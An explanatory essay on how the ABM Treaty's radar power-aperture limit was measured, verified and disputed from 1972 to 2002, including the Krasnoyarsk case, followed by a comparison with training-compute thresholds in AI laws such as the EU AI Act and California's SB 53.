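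The CIA could also measure the beam from many angles to map the antenna's pattern and add up the power it radiated in all directions, which gave power and gain separately. The best flight path was a straight line from the horizon to a point directly over the radar. Aircraft could seldom fly it, and some missions collected data only up to 15 degrees above the radar's horizon. Preparations took months, after which some projects needed fewer than six flights and others more than forty.

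The targets were mostly air-defence radars near a border or in allied countries. Poteat, who helped run the programme, remembers a C-97 cargo aircraft with hidden antennas flying in the Berlin corridors and an RB-47 reconnaissance aircraft flying around the Soviet periphery. The measurements showed that Soviet radars covered low altitudes far better than analysts had thought, so the Strategic Air Command changed its war plans to have bombers approach at a much lower altitude.

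Air-defence radars fell far below the treaty's limit, so success against them did not mean the CIA could do the same for an OLPAR deep in Siberia. Nance lists one project against Hen House, which flew a C-135 over the Barents Sea, but gives no result. The National Reconnaissance Office memo expressing doubt about such measurements dates from 1974, well after these flights, so the flights had evidently not settled the matter.

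The aircraft designers Poteat worked with needed to know a Soviet radar's power and beam pattern, and also how faint an echo it could detect. His team recorded a radar's pulses and sent them back with a changing delay, which made a non-existent aircraft appear on Soviet screens. They varied its apparent size and listened to Soviet communications to find out at which sizes the operators noticed it. The treaty's verifiers did not need to do this work, because the treaty's definition of potential leaves out the receiver's noise.

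### Signals from deep inside the Soviet Union

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines and pass through the upper atmosphere into space. A listening post on the ground therefore cannot detect a radar more than a few hundred kilometres inside the border unless something reflects the signal back.

In 1960 a U-2 photographed the huge antenna of the first known Hen House radar, near the Sary Shagan test range. American intelligence had no way to intercept its signal. According to Eliot's *Moon Bounce Elint*, Western listeners first picked it up in 1962, when the ionised cloud from a Soviet nuclear test reflected it by chance. The brief recording indicated an advanced radar, and the intelligence agencies looked for a more dependable reflector.

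The Americans used the Moon as a reflector. When a Soviet radar beam swept across it, some of the signal bounced back to Earth, where a receiver in the United States could detect it if the Moon was also above the horizon there. The reflected signal was more than a million billion times weaker than the signal an aircraft would receive 16 kilometres from the transmitter. Detecting it required dish antennas about 46 metres wide, and few existed.

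The Moon also distorts the signal. Most of the energy returns from an area only a few kilometres across, so the pulses keep much of their shape. If the whole surface scattered radio waves evenly, echoes from the Moon's edge would arrive 0.0116 seconds after those from its nearest point and smear each pulse beyond use. The pulses still vary in strength, because reflections from different humps on the surface can reinforce or cancel each other.

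The Moon was in a usable position for the station at Palo Alto, California, for only about 18 hours a month, because Hen House at Sary Shagan kept its beam low and swept a sector of just 31.9 degrees. The radar was also experimental and often switched off, and the Soviets could have avoided pointing it at the Moon.

The US Navy made the first interception in January 1964, from a dish on Chesapeake Bay, and the CIA's project at Palo Alto followed in August 1965. The Soviets made the task easier by sometimes tracking the Moon for up to half an hour, apparently for practice. Eliot reports that Hen House could scan the sky and pause briefly on each object it found, which meant a computer controlled it. It could also spread its signal over a wider band of frequencies to improve its range or measurement of speed. He put its peak power at about 25 megawatts but qualified the figure with "if correct".

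Multiplying this peak power by the duty cycles of 2.7% and 5% gives a mean power of 675 kilowatts or 1.25 megawatts. The calculation is rough, because the peak comes from the experimental radar and the duty cycles from later sites. The higher result also seems implausible, because the Dnepr, a later version, reportedly consumed 2 megawatts of electricity, and more than 60% of that would have had to leave the antenna as radio waves. The lower result implies about a third. With either result, Hen House would have reached the treaty limit with an antenna of less than 5 square metres, and its actual antenna was large enough to attract attention in U-2 photographs.

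The CIA also used Soviet missiles as reflectors. Poteat proposed pointing antennas at missiles during test flights to catch the signals of the radars tracking them. The project, called Melody, operated from a site on Iran's Caspian coast and intercepted nearly all the ground-based Soviet missile-tracking radars, including the missile-defence radars at a test range some 1,600 kilometres away.

His team put a receiver on an island in the Baltic to monitor a second Hen House, inland from Riga. The lower atmosphere scatters a small part of a strong signal beyond the horizon, so the unattended receiver picked up the radar's first transmission and every later one. Hen House steered its beam by changing frequency, so the engineers could work out where it was pointing from the exact frequency and match that direction to whatever was in that part of the sky.

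### When an error in power mattered

Suppose a photograph shows a radar face 30 metres by 30 metres. With an area of 900 square metres, it would reach the treaty's limit of three million watt-square metres at a mean power of about 3.3 kilowatts. Even the small Fan Song E could emit slightly more than that, and nobody builds a face this large for so little power. If an analyst estimates 100 kilowatts and the actual figure is only 10, the product falls from 90 million to 9 million, which is still three times the limit.

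A radar with a face of 10 square metres reaches the limit at 300 kilowatts, so whether it exceeds the limit depends on its power. If an analyst estimates the power at 300 kilowatts and could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the true product is between 1.5 and 6 million watt-square metres, which is between half the limit and twice the limit.

| Antenna | Area | Mean power at which the product reaches three million |
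|---|---|---|
| Small face | 10 m² | 300 kW |
| MSR | 13 m² | 230 kW |
| Large face | 900 m² | 3.3 kW |
| Krasnoyarsk transmitter, at most | 1,770 m² | 1.7 kW |
| Krasnoyarsk receiver, at most | 8,700 m² | 0.35 kW |

The same twofold error has a modest effect on range. If the power is twice the estimate, the range is 19% longer, and if it is half, the range is 16% shorter. An estimate this uncertain could be good enough for a military planner, but not for a diplomat who wanted to accuse the other side of a breach.

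Even after a careful measurement, the two sides could have disagreed about whether a radar near the limit exceeded it. Engineers usually express errors in power in decibels, and an error of one decibel is about 26%. With that uncertainty, a radar whose potential was measured at three million could have had a true potential anywhere from 2.4 to 3.8 million.

In these doubtful cases, a cheater gained the least from each radar. Such radars could still matter in large numbers, though, and small radars were also harder to count. A very large radar was over the limit by any method of measurement, and the photographs showed this before the owner could switch it on. The rule was meant to give years of warning, so early evidence about area was more useful than precise evidence about power that came only once the radar was working.

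### A visit to Krasnoyarsk

In September 1987 an American group toured the Krasnoyarsk radar. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) described them as the first Westerners on the site. The Soviet Academy of Sciences and senior Soviet officials had invited them after contacts between Soviet scientists and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental and arms-control group.

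Democratic congressmen Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody went with four congressional staff members and two scientists. The staff members were Jeffrey Moore, Christopher Paine, Robert Sherman and Anthony Battista, an electronics expert from the House Armed Services Committee. The scientists were Charles Archimbeau, a seismologist, and Thomas Cochran, a nuclear physicist.

They spent about four hours there and saw several floors of the receiver building and two of the transmitter building. They took about 1,000 photographs and more than two hours of videotape, and brought home samples of the concrete. They could not measure the radar's power, since it was at least two years from completion.

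The group found cheap materials, poor workmanship, and no walls reinforced to withstand a nuclear explosion. It concluded that the radar was unlikely ever to be usable in a missile defence. A State Department spokesman said that nothing in the available information changed the Reagan administration's view that the radar was illegal.

In The Christian Science Monitor's *A visit to Krasnoyarsk*, Moody wrote that the radar would operate at the wrong frequency for managing a missile defence or for its official purpose, tracking objects in space. He did not give the frequency or explain how the group knew it. They may have estimated it from the spacing of the radar's elements. If Krasnoyarsk used about the same wavelength as Hen House, its elements would have been roughly a metre apart, which a visitor could have checked with a tape measure.

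Moody thought the Krasnoyarsk radar was most likely meant for early warning, mainly because of its location. But he noted that an early-warning radar should have hardened walls and its own power generation, and that Krasnoyarsk appeared to have neither. Because the lack of hardening counted against both early warning and missile defence, it did little to help choose between them.

*Radar enigma*, an opinion column in The Christian Science Monitor, disputed the inference on different grounds. It argued that Soviet equipment was often crude but still worked, and that a fragile radar might be good enough for a country that struck first and then had to stop only its enemy's few remaining missiles. The column reported that Battista, whom it considered the best informed of the visitors, expected a marginally efficient early-warning radar.

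Official inspectors made a similar trip that December. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987), a team under Manfred Eimer of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency examined and photographed components of two disputed radars, near Moscow and Gomel. Both visits depended on Soviet consent, because the treaty did not require either side to allow them. Cochran thought published data would have been better. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Laser Facility Seen As No Threat* quotes him telling a Soviet reporter that with such openness "these site visits wouldn't be necessary".

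### Why the measurements did not reveal purpose

The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar was about which exception, if any, applied to it, which depended on the radar's purpose. The radar was so large that neither side disputed that its potential exceeded three million.

The National Photographic Interpretation Center tried to infer this from the radar's tilt. Krasnoyarsk leaned back 20 degrees, like the other Soviet early-warning radars the center had measured. Hen House early-warning radars, also tilted 20 degrees, could follow warheads from the horizon to about 65 degrees above it, which fits a beam that steers 45 degrees from straight ahead. The two large radars that managed the Moscow defence leaned back 25 degrees, and the four faces of a radar that guided its interceptors leaned back 30. A set of Hen House antennas for tracking satellites, tilted at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees, covered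 the whole sky.

The tilt is good evidence that the radar was not meant to follow objects overhead. It is much weaker evidence of whether the radar was meant for early warning or for managing a defence, because the tilts of those two types differed by only 5 degrees. Both jobs begin with finding warheads near the horizon, and a radar tilted for early warning could see nearly all the sky that the Moscow radars saw.

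Signals did not settle the purpose of Hen House either. Eliot concluded from its power, scanning and computer control that it was "a new, sophisticated ABM radar". The 1984 imagery report classed most Hen Houses as early-warning radars and a few as satellite trackers. The receiver in the Baltic recorded a Hen House tracking American reconnaissance satellites from their first orbit, and Poteat adds that the radar tracked aircraft just as well and as often. These accounts could all be accurate, because a powerful phased-array radar can do all of these jobs. The same was true of American radars. *U.S. Is Challenged on Soviet Radar* cites experts who noted that Pave Paws, an early-warning radar, also tracked objects in space.

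One side could at least detect a forbidden test by observing the other side's radar in operation. Poteat claims that Melody picked up the tracking radar of the SA-5 anti-aircraft missile following ballistic missiles, and that Kissinger then read the dates and times to his Soviet counterpart. His chronology is loose, since he places the episode during negotiations for the treaty that the tests supposedly violated. The method is sound, but it works only if the radar's owner runs such a test. A radar that has never taken part in one may have no forbidden purpose, may be unfinished, or may be held in reserve for a crisis.

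For Krasnoyarsk, the best outside evidence was its location and orientation. The radar stood about 760 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia, where it filled a gap in early-warning coverage. An internal Soviet note by Katayev (1986) confirmed the early-warning role, describing the antenna as facing inland to cover the north-eastern missile threat. Soviet officials were still telling the Americans at the time that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

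## How did the limit work in practice from 1972 to 2002?

For thirty years the two governments argued about what certain radars were for, where they stood and whether they counted as deployed, but rarely about whether a radar exceeded three million watt-square metres. In 1978 they also used that figure in a rule about radars for weapons tests. In their most serious dispute, over the radar near Krasnoyarsk, both sides knew it was far above the limit, and its legality depended on an exception. In 1997 they agreed to use missile speeds instead of radar potential to distinguish strategic missile defences from defences against shorter-range missiles.

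### Test radars and the statements of 1978

A country that develops missiles needs instrumentation radars, which measure how a weapon flies during a test. These radars did not clearly fall under any exception in Agreed Statement F, because the exception for test ranges was for ABM radars. They also caused trouble under Article VI(a), which barred both sides from testing non-ABM radars "in an ABM mode", because it is hard for an outside observer to tell a radar measuring a warhead's flight from one being tested for missile defence. In the 1970s the United States suspected that the Soviet Union was testing air-defence radars in an ABM mode at Sary Shagan. The Soviets stopped soon after American officials raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission.

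On 1 November 1978 the two commissioners of the Standing Consultative Commission initialled the *Agreed Statement Regarding Certain Provisions of Articles II, IV, and VI*, which defines when a radar is tested in an ABM mode. A radar meets the definition if it tracks and guides an ABM interceptor, or if it tracks a strategic missile together with an ABM radar that is guiding an interceptor. Tracking a warhead is not enough by itself. The definition exempts radars for early warning, space tracking and verification, and any radar that a state builds and uses only as instrumentation.

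The last exemption would have let a state label any large radar as test equipment and put it anywhere. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (Buchheim, 1978) closed this loophole with rules about where instrumentation radars could be located. His Soviet counterpart accepted the same rules, word for word, in *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov* (Ustinov, 1978).

| Instrumentation radar | Where it could stand |
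|---|---|
| Phased array above three million | Only at the ABM test ranges |
| Phased array at or below three million that measures strategic missiles in flight | At the ABM test ranges, or where test missiles come down |
| Phased array at or below three million that does not measure them | Anywhere |
| Radar without a phased array | Anywhere |

The limit determined how much each side had to trust the other's account of a radar's purpose. A state could describe a radar that exceeded three million as test equipment only if it was at one of a few places that the other side knew about and could watch. It had much more freedom in describing radars at or below the limit, though any that measured strategic missiles still had to be located where those missiles were tested.

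The test ranges had been in dispute. In 1975 the Soviet Union took apart an ABM radar at Sary Shagan, a modular type the Americans called Flat Twin, and moved it to the Kamchatka peninsula within months. It then said Kamchatka was also an ABM test range, although it had not previously named Kamchatka as one. The 1978 statement lists Kamchatka among the ranges that existed in 1972. It also requires a state that opens a new range to notify the other within 30 days of starting construction.

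Flat Twin posed a difficulty for the treaty, which relied on radars being slow to build. A 1978 US government report estimated that a single site with the new equipment would take about half a year to build, but a nationwide system would still take years.

The commissioners did not settle how to calculate a radar's potential, but they agreed that early-warning and space-tracking radars can both track strategic missiles during normal operation. An observer who saw a large radar track a warhead therefore could not tell from that which kind of radar it was.

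### The case against Krasnoyarsk

American analysts identified the Krasnoyarsk radar in July 1983, and the United States questioned it in the Standing Consultative Commission that autumn. From 1984 the Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty.

The Soviet Union replied that the radar would track objects in space. Agreed Statement F allowed space-tracking radars of any size, anywhere, so the radar would have been lawful if this were true. The United States said it was an early-warning radar, which the treaty required to be on the edge of the country and face outward. The radar was inland and did not face outward. It also closely resembled other new Soviet early-warning radars and filled a gap in their coverage. The Soviets had no convincing explanation of why a space-tracking radar would need that design and orientation at that site.

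The United States also charged, in its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), that Krasnoyarsk was part of a radar network that could support a missile defence. The evidence for this charge was weaker. The radar's reported frequency was about 150 megahertz, less than a tenth that of modern radars used to guide interceptors. It would have tracked warheads less accurately than those radars, and nuclear explosions could easily have blinded it. Harold Brown, a former secretary of defense, said in 1985 that it was an early-warning radar in the wrong place and not a great threat.

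The Soviet Union made a counter-accusation about two American early-warning radars, at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain, where the United States was replacing older equipment with large phased arrays. Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues (1987) argued in *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, a memo for the Soviet leadership, that the treaty forbade new phased-array early-warning radars outside a country's own territory. The United States said that it was only modernising existing radars. The Soviet complaint had some merit, because the treaty let existing early-warning radars stay but had no rule about replacing one with a much more capable type.

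### Six years of offers

In October 1985 the Soviet Union offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States gave up the radars at Thule and Fylingdales. In October 1987, a month after the American congressmen's visit, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced a halt to construction. It is unclear how complete this halt was. The American statement of August 1988 mentions only a slowdown, and the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* dates the halt to October 1988.

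The November 1987 memo suggested that, as a last resort, the Soviet Union dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries promised not to leave the treaty for ten years. In July 1988 Soviet negotiators offered to remove the equipment, but not the buildings, if the United States returned to the traditional reading of the treaty. In 1985 the Reagan administration had announced a looser reading, under which it could test space-based defences that used new technologies such as lasers.

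The Soviets also proposed using the radar for space work, which they had officially claimed was its purpose. At the treaty review in August 1988, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, a Soviet official informally suggested that the two countries run the radar together to track objects in deep space. The following month, Gorbachev proposed turning it into an international centre for space research.

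These proposals would have left a working antenna, and the Soviet Union could have ended the joint arrangement and gone back to using it for early warning. The proposals might have been enough if the treaty had regulated only a radar's declared and actual use. The United States insisted that the Soviets dismantle the radar. The U.S. State Department memo *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* left open the possibility of a space facility on the site, but only after the radar was gone. The George H. W. Bush administration later said that the Soviets had to remove enough of the radar to restore the lead time that the treaty was meant to provide.

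The United States applied pressure by refusing to conclude a treaty on strategic offensive weapons while the radar stood and by threatening to declare a material breach, a violation serious enough to justify suspending or ending the ABM Treaty. It neither suspended nor ended the ABM Treaty, so the Soviet Union could still save it by giving way.

In September 1989, at a meeting in Wyoming, the Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the US secretary of state, James Baker, that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar without conditions. On 23 October he admitted the violation to the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that he called the station "as big as an Egyptian pyramid".

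Shevardnadze also said that the leadership had taken four years to "sort out matters with this station". This account favored him and his colleagues, since Katayev's internal note had acknowledged the violation in December 1986 and Shevardnadze was among those who signed the 1987 memo proposing further bargaining. The Soviets were also slow to start dismantling the station. In February 1990 the United States reported that they had not begun, although a large crane had reportedly reached the site.

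The Soviet Union apparently chose the inland site because it was cheaper. According to a book by two former Soviet arms-control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, cited in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), a lawful site in the far north, such as Norilsk, had a brutal climate and no infrastructure to support construction. After a long internal debate, the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff chose Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet Union therefore seems to have broken the rule knowingly, to save money on early warning rather than to prepare a nationwide missile defence.

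A smaller dispute began in 1987 over the meaning of "deploy", which the treaty did not define. American intelligence found parts of a dismantled Flat Twin and an empty container from another ABM radar near an electronics plant in Gomel, in Soviet Belarus. The treaty allowed ABM radars only at the permitted sites and test ranges, whatever their potential, and the United States called the parts an illegal deployment. The Soviet Union said it planned to use them in civilian industry. It let American officials inspect them and destroyed them in the winter of 1988–89. This concession was easier than the one over Krasnoyarsk because the Soviet Union lost only some used equipment.

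### Can an exception depend on purpose?

The space-tracking exception was hard to enforce because large early-warning radars can also track satellites. The Soviet claim that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for space tracking was therefore, as Arms Control Wonk puts it, "not entirely false", and showing that the radar could detect missiles did not disprove it. The Americans had to show that its design and location suited early warning much better, which they did convincingly. The Soviet Union still took six years to admit this, and did so under a leadership that wanted better relations and an agreement on offensive weapons.

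The early-warning exception also depended on a radar's purpose, but it was easier to apply because the radar had to stand on the border and face outward, which anyone with a good satellite photograph and a map could check. Calling an inland early-warning radar a space-tracking radar was an obvious way around these conditions.

At the 1988 review the Soviets proposed clarifying the rules for large phased-array radars, but the Americans would not discuss this until the Soviet Union had resolved the Krasnoyarsk violation. Around 1990 American supporters of the treaty suggested capping the number of large phased-array radars or of their faces, or requiring each government to get the other's consent for new ones, much as the Americans had proposed in 1971. They also suggested requiring space-tracking radars to be physically unable to look anywhere but upward.

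The upward-looking rule would have suited the problem best, because a radar that could see only high in the sky could still track satellites overhead but would detect approaching warheads too late to give much warning. An exception based on purpose can work if it requires a visible feature that helps with the permitted job and hinders the forbidden one. If the same hardware does both jobs equally well, the exception depends on the owner's honesty or on a cap that applies regardless of purpose.

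However, limits on where a radar can be built cannot prevent it from being given a new use later. The radars at Thule and Fylingdales, for example, were upgraded for missile defence after the treaty ended.

### Shorter-range missiles in the 1990s

The treaty restricted only defences against strategic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud short-range ballistic missile killed 28 American service members and injured 98. The United States then gave priority to theatre missile defences, which protect troops and allies in a regional war. THAAD was the most ambitious of these.

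THAAD's radar was within the limit of three million for non-ABM radars, as Faggioli (1996) noted in *Twixt Scilla and Charybdis*, a US Army colonel's defence of the programme. THAAD's opponents worried about the system as a whole. In 1994 Lisbeth Gronlund and colleagues argued that a system able to stop the faster theatre missiles would almost certainly have significant capability against strategic ones.

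Faggioli replied that the critics' calculations showed how far an interceptor could reach, not how many warheads it would destroy, and left out decoys and other countermeasures. His objection was reasonable for a large Soviet-style attack. But a 2004 report on THAAD quoted someone involved in the programme as saying that the system had some unplanned capability against intercontinental missiles because its radar was performing better than expected. That supports the critics' view that there was little difference between theatre and strategic defences.

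The treaty never precisely defined "strategic missile". Faggioli gives the example of the Soviet SS-N-5, which had a range of about 1,400 kilometres. Under the 1972 agreement on offensive weapons, the missile counted as strategic on a nuclear-powered submarine but not on a diesel-electric one.

In 1993 President Bill Clinton proposed to classify defences by the targets they had been tested against. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, the United States wanted to ensure that the treaty would not restrict its advanced theatre defences. Russia wanted limits on what those defences could do because it feared that the United States might use them against Russian missiles.

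Around 1990 some American supporters of the treaty suggested that a cap on the capabilities of air-defence radars might be useful, but they thought a cap on interceptor speed mattered more. Air-defence radars could rarely find a small, fast warhead without outside help. They were also likely to become more powerful anyway in order to detect stealth aircraft, so a cap would have interfered with ordinary air defence.

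The two agreed statements of 26 September 1997 contain no figure for radar potential. The Arms Control Association's *New START II and ABM Documents* reproduces their text. The signatories were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Under the First Agreed Statement, a theatre-defence interceptor, launcher or radar complied with Article VI(a) if its tests stayed within three limits:

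- The interceptor never exceeded 3 kilometres per second.
- The target missile never exceeded 5 kilometres per second.
- The target missile's range was no more than 3,500 kilometres.

A system that met these conditions was "deemed" to have no capability against strategic missiles, even if its hardware could intercept one. The treaty had treated the MSR's potential similarly.

The two limits on targets describe nearly the same missile. If one ignores the atmosphere and the time the engine burns, the lowest speed v that can carry a missile over a given range is

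v² = (2GM/r) × sin(φ/2) / (1 + sin(φ/2))

G is the gravitational constant, M is the Earth's mass and r is its radius. The angle φ is the missile's range divided by r, in radians.

| Missile | Range | Minimum speed |
|---|---|---|
| SS-N-5 | 1,400 km | 3.5 km/s |
| Fastest target allowed in 1997 | 3,500 km | 5.2 km/s |
| Typical intercontinental missile | 10,000 km | 7.2 km/s |

The 1997 line was therefore generous by the standards of 1972, since it let a theatre defence be tested against targets considerably faster than an old strategic missile. It also left a fairly small gap in speed between theatre and intercontinental missiles. The illustrative radar at the treaty limit, which detects a warhead at 645 kilometres, would give 129 seconds of warning of a target moving at 5 kilometres per second and 92 seconds at 7 kilometres per second.

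Speed was easier to check than radar power because each side could track the other's test missiles with its own sensors. But the rule limited only what a system had demonstrated, not what it could do. A cautious military planner might have been unwilling to rely on an untested capability in a real attack, but a cautious opponent could not count on that.

The Second Agreed Statement covered systems with interceptors faster than 3 kilometres per second. It applied the same limits to their targets but did not deem the systems compliant, so each government would still have had to judge their compliance for itself. A separate agreement provided for yearly exchanges of information about THAAD, a planned US Navy system and the S-300V, a comparable system deployed by the former Soviet states. The 1978 definition of testing in an ABM mode did not change. All five countries had to ratify the package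 before it could take effect, and the United States never did.

Aircraft and satellites could use infrared sensors to follow warheads by their heat, taking over much of a large radar's work. These sensors raised a different problem because they emit no beam that a rival could measure. A rival could see the size of a sensor's mirror, which plays a role similar to a radar's antenna area, but missile-defence satellites needed mirrors about the same size as those on satellites for astronomy or space tracking. Much of a sensor's performance also depends on detectors and computers hidden inside it.

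Some opponents of the treaty wanted to abolish such limits. The Heritage Foundation's *Removing the ABM Treaty Obstacle to U.S. and Soviet Defenses Against Missiles* proposed ending all restrictions on missile-defence sensors, partly because some were "virtually impossible to verify". That was a reasonable criticism of limits on infrared sensors, but not of limits on the largest radars, which were easy to recognise from photographs.

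### The end of the limit

By the late 1990s the United States was planning to defend its whole territory against a small number of long-range missiles, which Article I prohibited. In January 2000 the Clinton administration gave Russia a draft amendment. The draft would at first have allowed 100 interceptors at one site, but from March 2001 either country could have demanded talks on a larger defence, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Draft Protocol to the ABM Treaty and Associated 'Talking Points'*.

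Russia refused to change the treaty, which it called the cornerstone of strategic stability. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (Podvig, 2000) points out that Russia's attitude had shifted several times in the preceding years, although its officials denied this.

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, and the United States left the treaty on 13 June 2002, ending the power-aperture limit of three million. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, work began a few days later on a missile-defence site in Alaska that the treaty had prohibited. The Soviet Union had warned in 1991 that it would leave START, the treaty reducing strategic weapons, if the United States violated the ABM Treaty. But the Congressional Research Service's *Ballistic Missile Defense and Offensive Arms Reductions* notes that Russia stayed in START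 after the American withdrawal.

No arms-control agreement appears to limit radar potential today. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped missiles, bombers and warheads but not radars.

Both countries have since built large radars that the treaty would have barred. In October 2015 the United States awarded Lockheed Martin a $784 million contract for the Long Range Discrimination Radar at Clear, in central Alaska. Mostly Missile Defense's *New S-Band Missile Defense Radars in the Pacific* (2019) puts the total cost at more than $1.1 billion, including construction. The treaty would have prohibited this radar whatever its power-aperture product, because it is for missile defence and stands outside any permitted area. Russia has built a newer type of early-warning radar, the Voronezh, near Yeniseysk, in the same inland region as the radar the Soviet Union agreed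 in 1989 to dismantle.

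## What is a training-compute threshold for AI, and why was compute chosen?

Several laws on artificial intelligence (AI) now use a single number to determine which models they cover, as the radar limit did for radars. The number is a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations and California at 10²⁶. A developer may exceed either threshold but then takes on extra duties, whereas the radar limit was a ban. The nearest equivalent to that ban is a draft treaty by an American research institute, which would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.

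### Two ways to count

Most of the operations are multiplications and additions of floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation, so the unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. It measures the total amount of work, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, in FLOP per second, corresponds to the car's speed.

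A language model contains billions of numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer runs it on trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make its predictions more accurate.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe two ways to calculate the total. One starts from the model. A prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the adjustments takes about twice as many, so each token costs about six operations per parameter:

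training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. It is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. Suppose a developer runs 16,000 chips at 40% utilisation for 65 days, or 5.6 million seconds, and each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about that of Nvidia's H100. The total is again about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

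Multiplying peak speed by utilisation gives a mean speed, much as multiplying a radar's peak power by its duty cycle gives its mean power. Training compute is that mean speed multiplied by training time, so a developer with half as many chips can reach the same total by training for twice as long. A radar's potential doesn't depend on how long it runs.

These inputs are close to those of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100s. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for that model, about 6% below a more detailed calculation. Across 23 models whose developers had published enough information, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That difference is small compared with the tenfold gap between thresholds in different laws, but it can still determine whether a model near a threshold falls above or below it. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both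 figures and take their geometric mean.

### What counts as training

Developers usually train a model in stages. Pre-training on a huge body of text uses most of the compute, and post-training teaches the model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, but the EU's AI Act counts "cumulative" compute. According to an explanatory recital, this includes fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and generating synthetic data (training material that other models produce).

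The choice can matter a great deal. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning added only about 1% to the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, but post-training took about 20% of the total for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. In an older and more extreme example, AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it, so a rule that counted only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

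The proposed rule counts any computation that changes the final model's parameters or produces training material tailored to that model's current state. This includes self-play but excludes abandoned experiments. It also excludes generating synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models, although the Act's recital lists synthetic data generation as part of the count.

Training compute is harder to count for combined models. If a developer merges ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each into one system whose parts handle different inputs, the system could count as 10²⁶ FLOP, or as 10²⁵ on the grounds that it is not ten times as capable. Erben and colleagues prefer to count only the compute of the largest part, but concede that a developer could use this rule to hide compute.

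### The lines in law and in draft

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Commission can also impose these duties on a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable. A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. To qualify, a model above that threshold must also be able to do many kinds of task, which would exclude a large weather-forecasting system.

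These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced that its AI Office could enforce them from 2 August 2026. The EU had amended the Act a week earlier, mainly to postpone rules on high-risk uses of AI, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the amendments did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models.

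The United States set the first compute threshold in October 2023, when President Joe Biden's executive order imposed reporting requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Donald Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025. The Commerce Department used the same figure in its January 2025 Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which restricted exports of advanced chips and models. Within four months, the department announced that it would rescind the framework (Gupta and Reddie, 2026, *The LLM Mirage*).

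Some state laws still use a compute threshold. California's governor vetoed an early bill, SB 1047, but the state later adopted SB 53, which uses the 10²⁶ threshold. New York's RAISE Act uses it too.

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until developers can build it safely. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, also from the institute, explains the thresholds. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. For training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to declare the run, get approval in advance and accept monitoring, and the treaty's governing body could pause the work. People could keep using existing models, including those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, but could not add more than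 10²³ FLOP of post-training to them.

The last column of the table shows how long the worked example's cluster (16,000 chips at 40% utilisation) would take to reach each threshold.

| Training compute | Rule | Effect above the line | Status in October 2026 | Time on the example cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Draft treaty | Approval and monitoring | Proposal | 26 minutes |
| 10²³ | EU guidance | Basic duties for general-purpose models | In use | 4 hours |
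| 10²⁴ | Draft treaty | Ban | Proposal | 1.8 days |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction and incident reporting | In force | 18 days |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | Safety disclosures and incident reporting | In force | 6 months |
| 10²⁶ | New York's RAISE Act | Safety disclosures and incident reporting | Takes effect January 2027 | 6 months |
| 10²⁶ | US executive order of 2023 | Reporting to the government | Revoked | 6 months |

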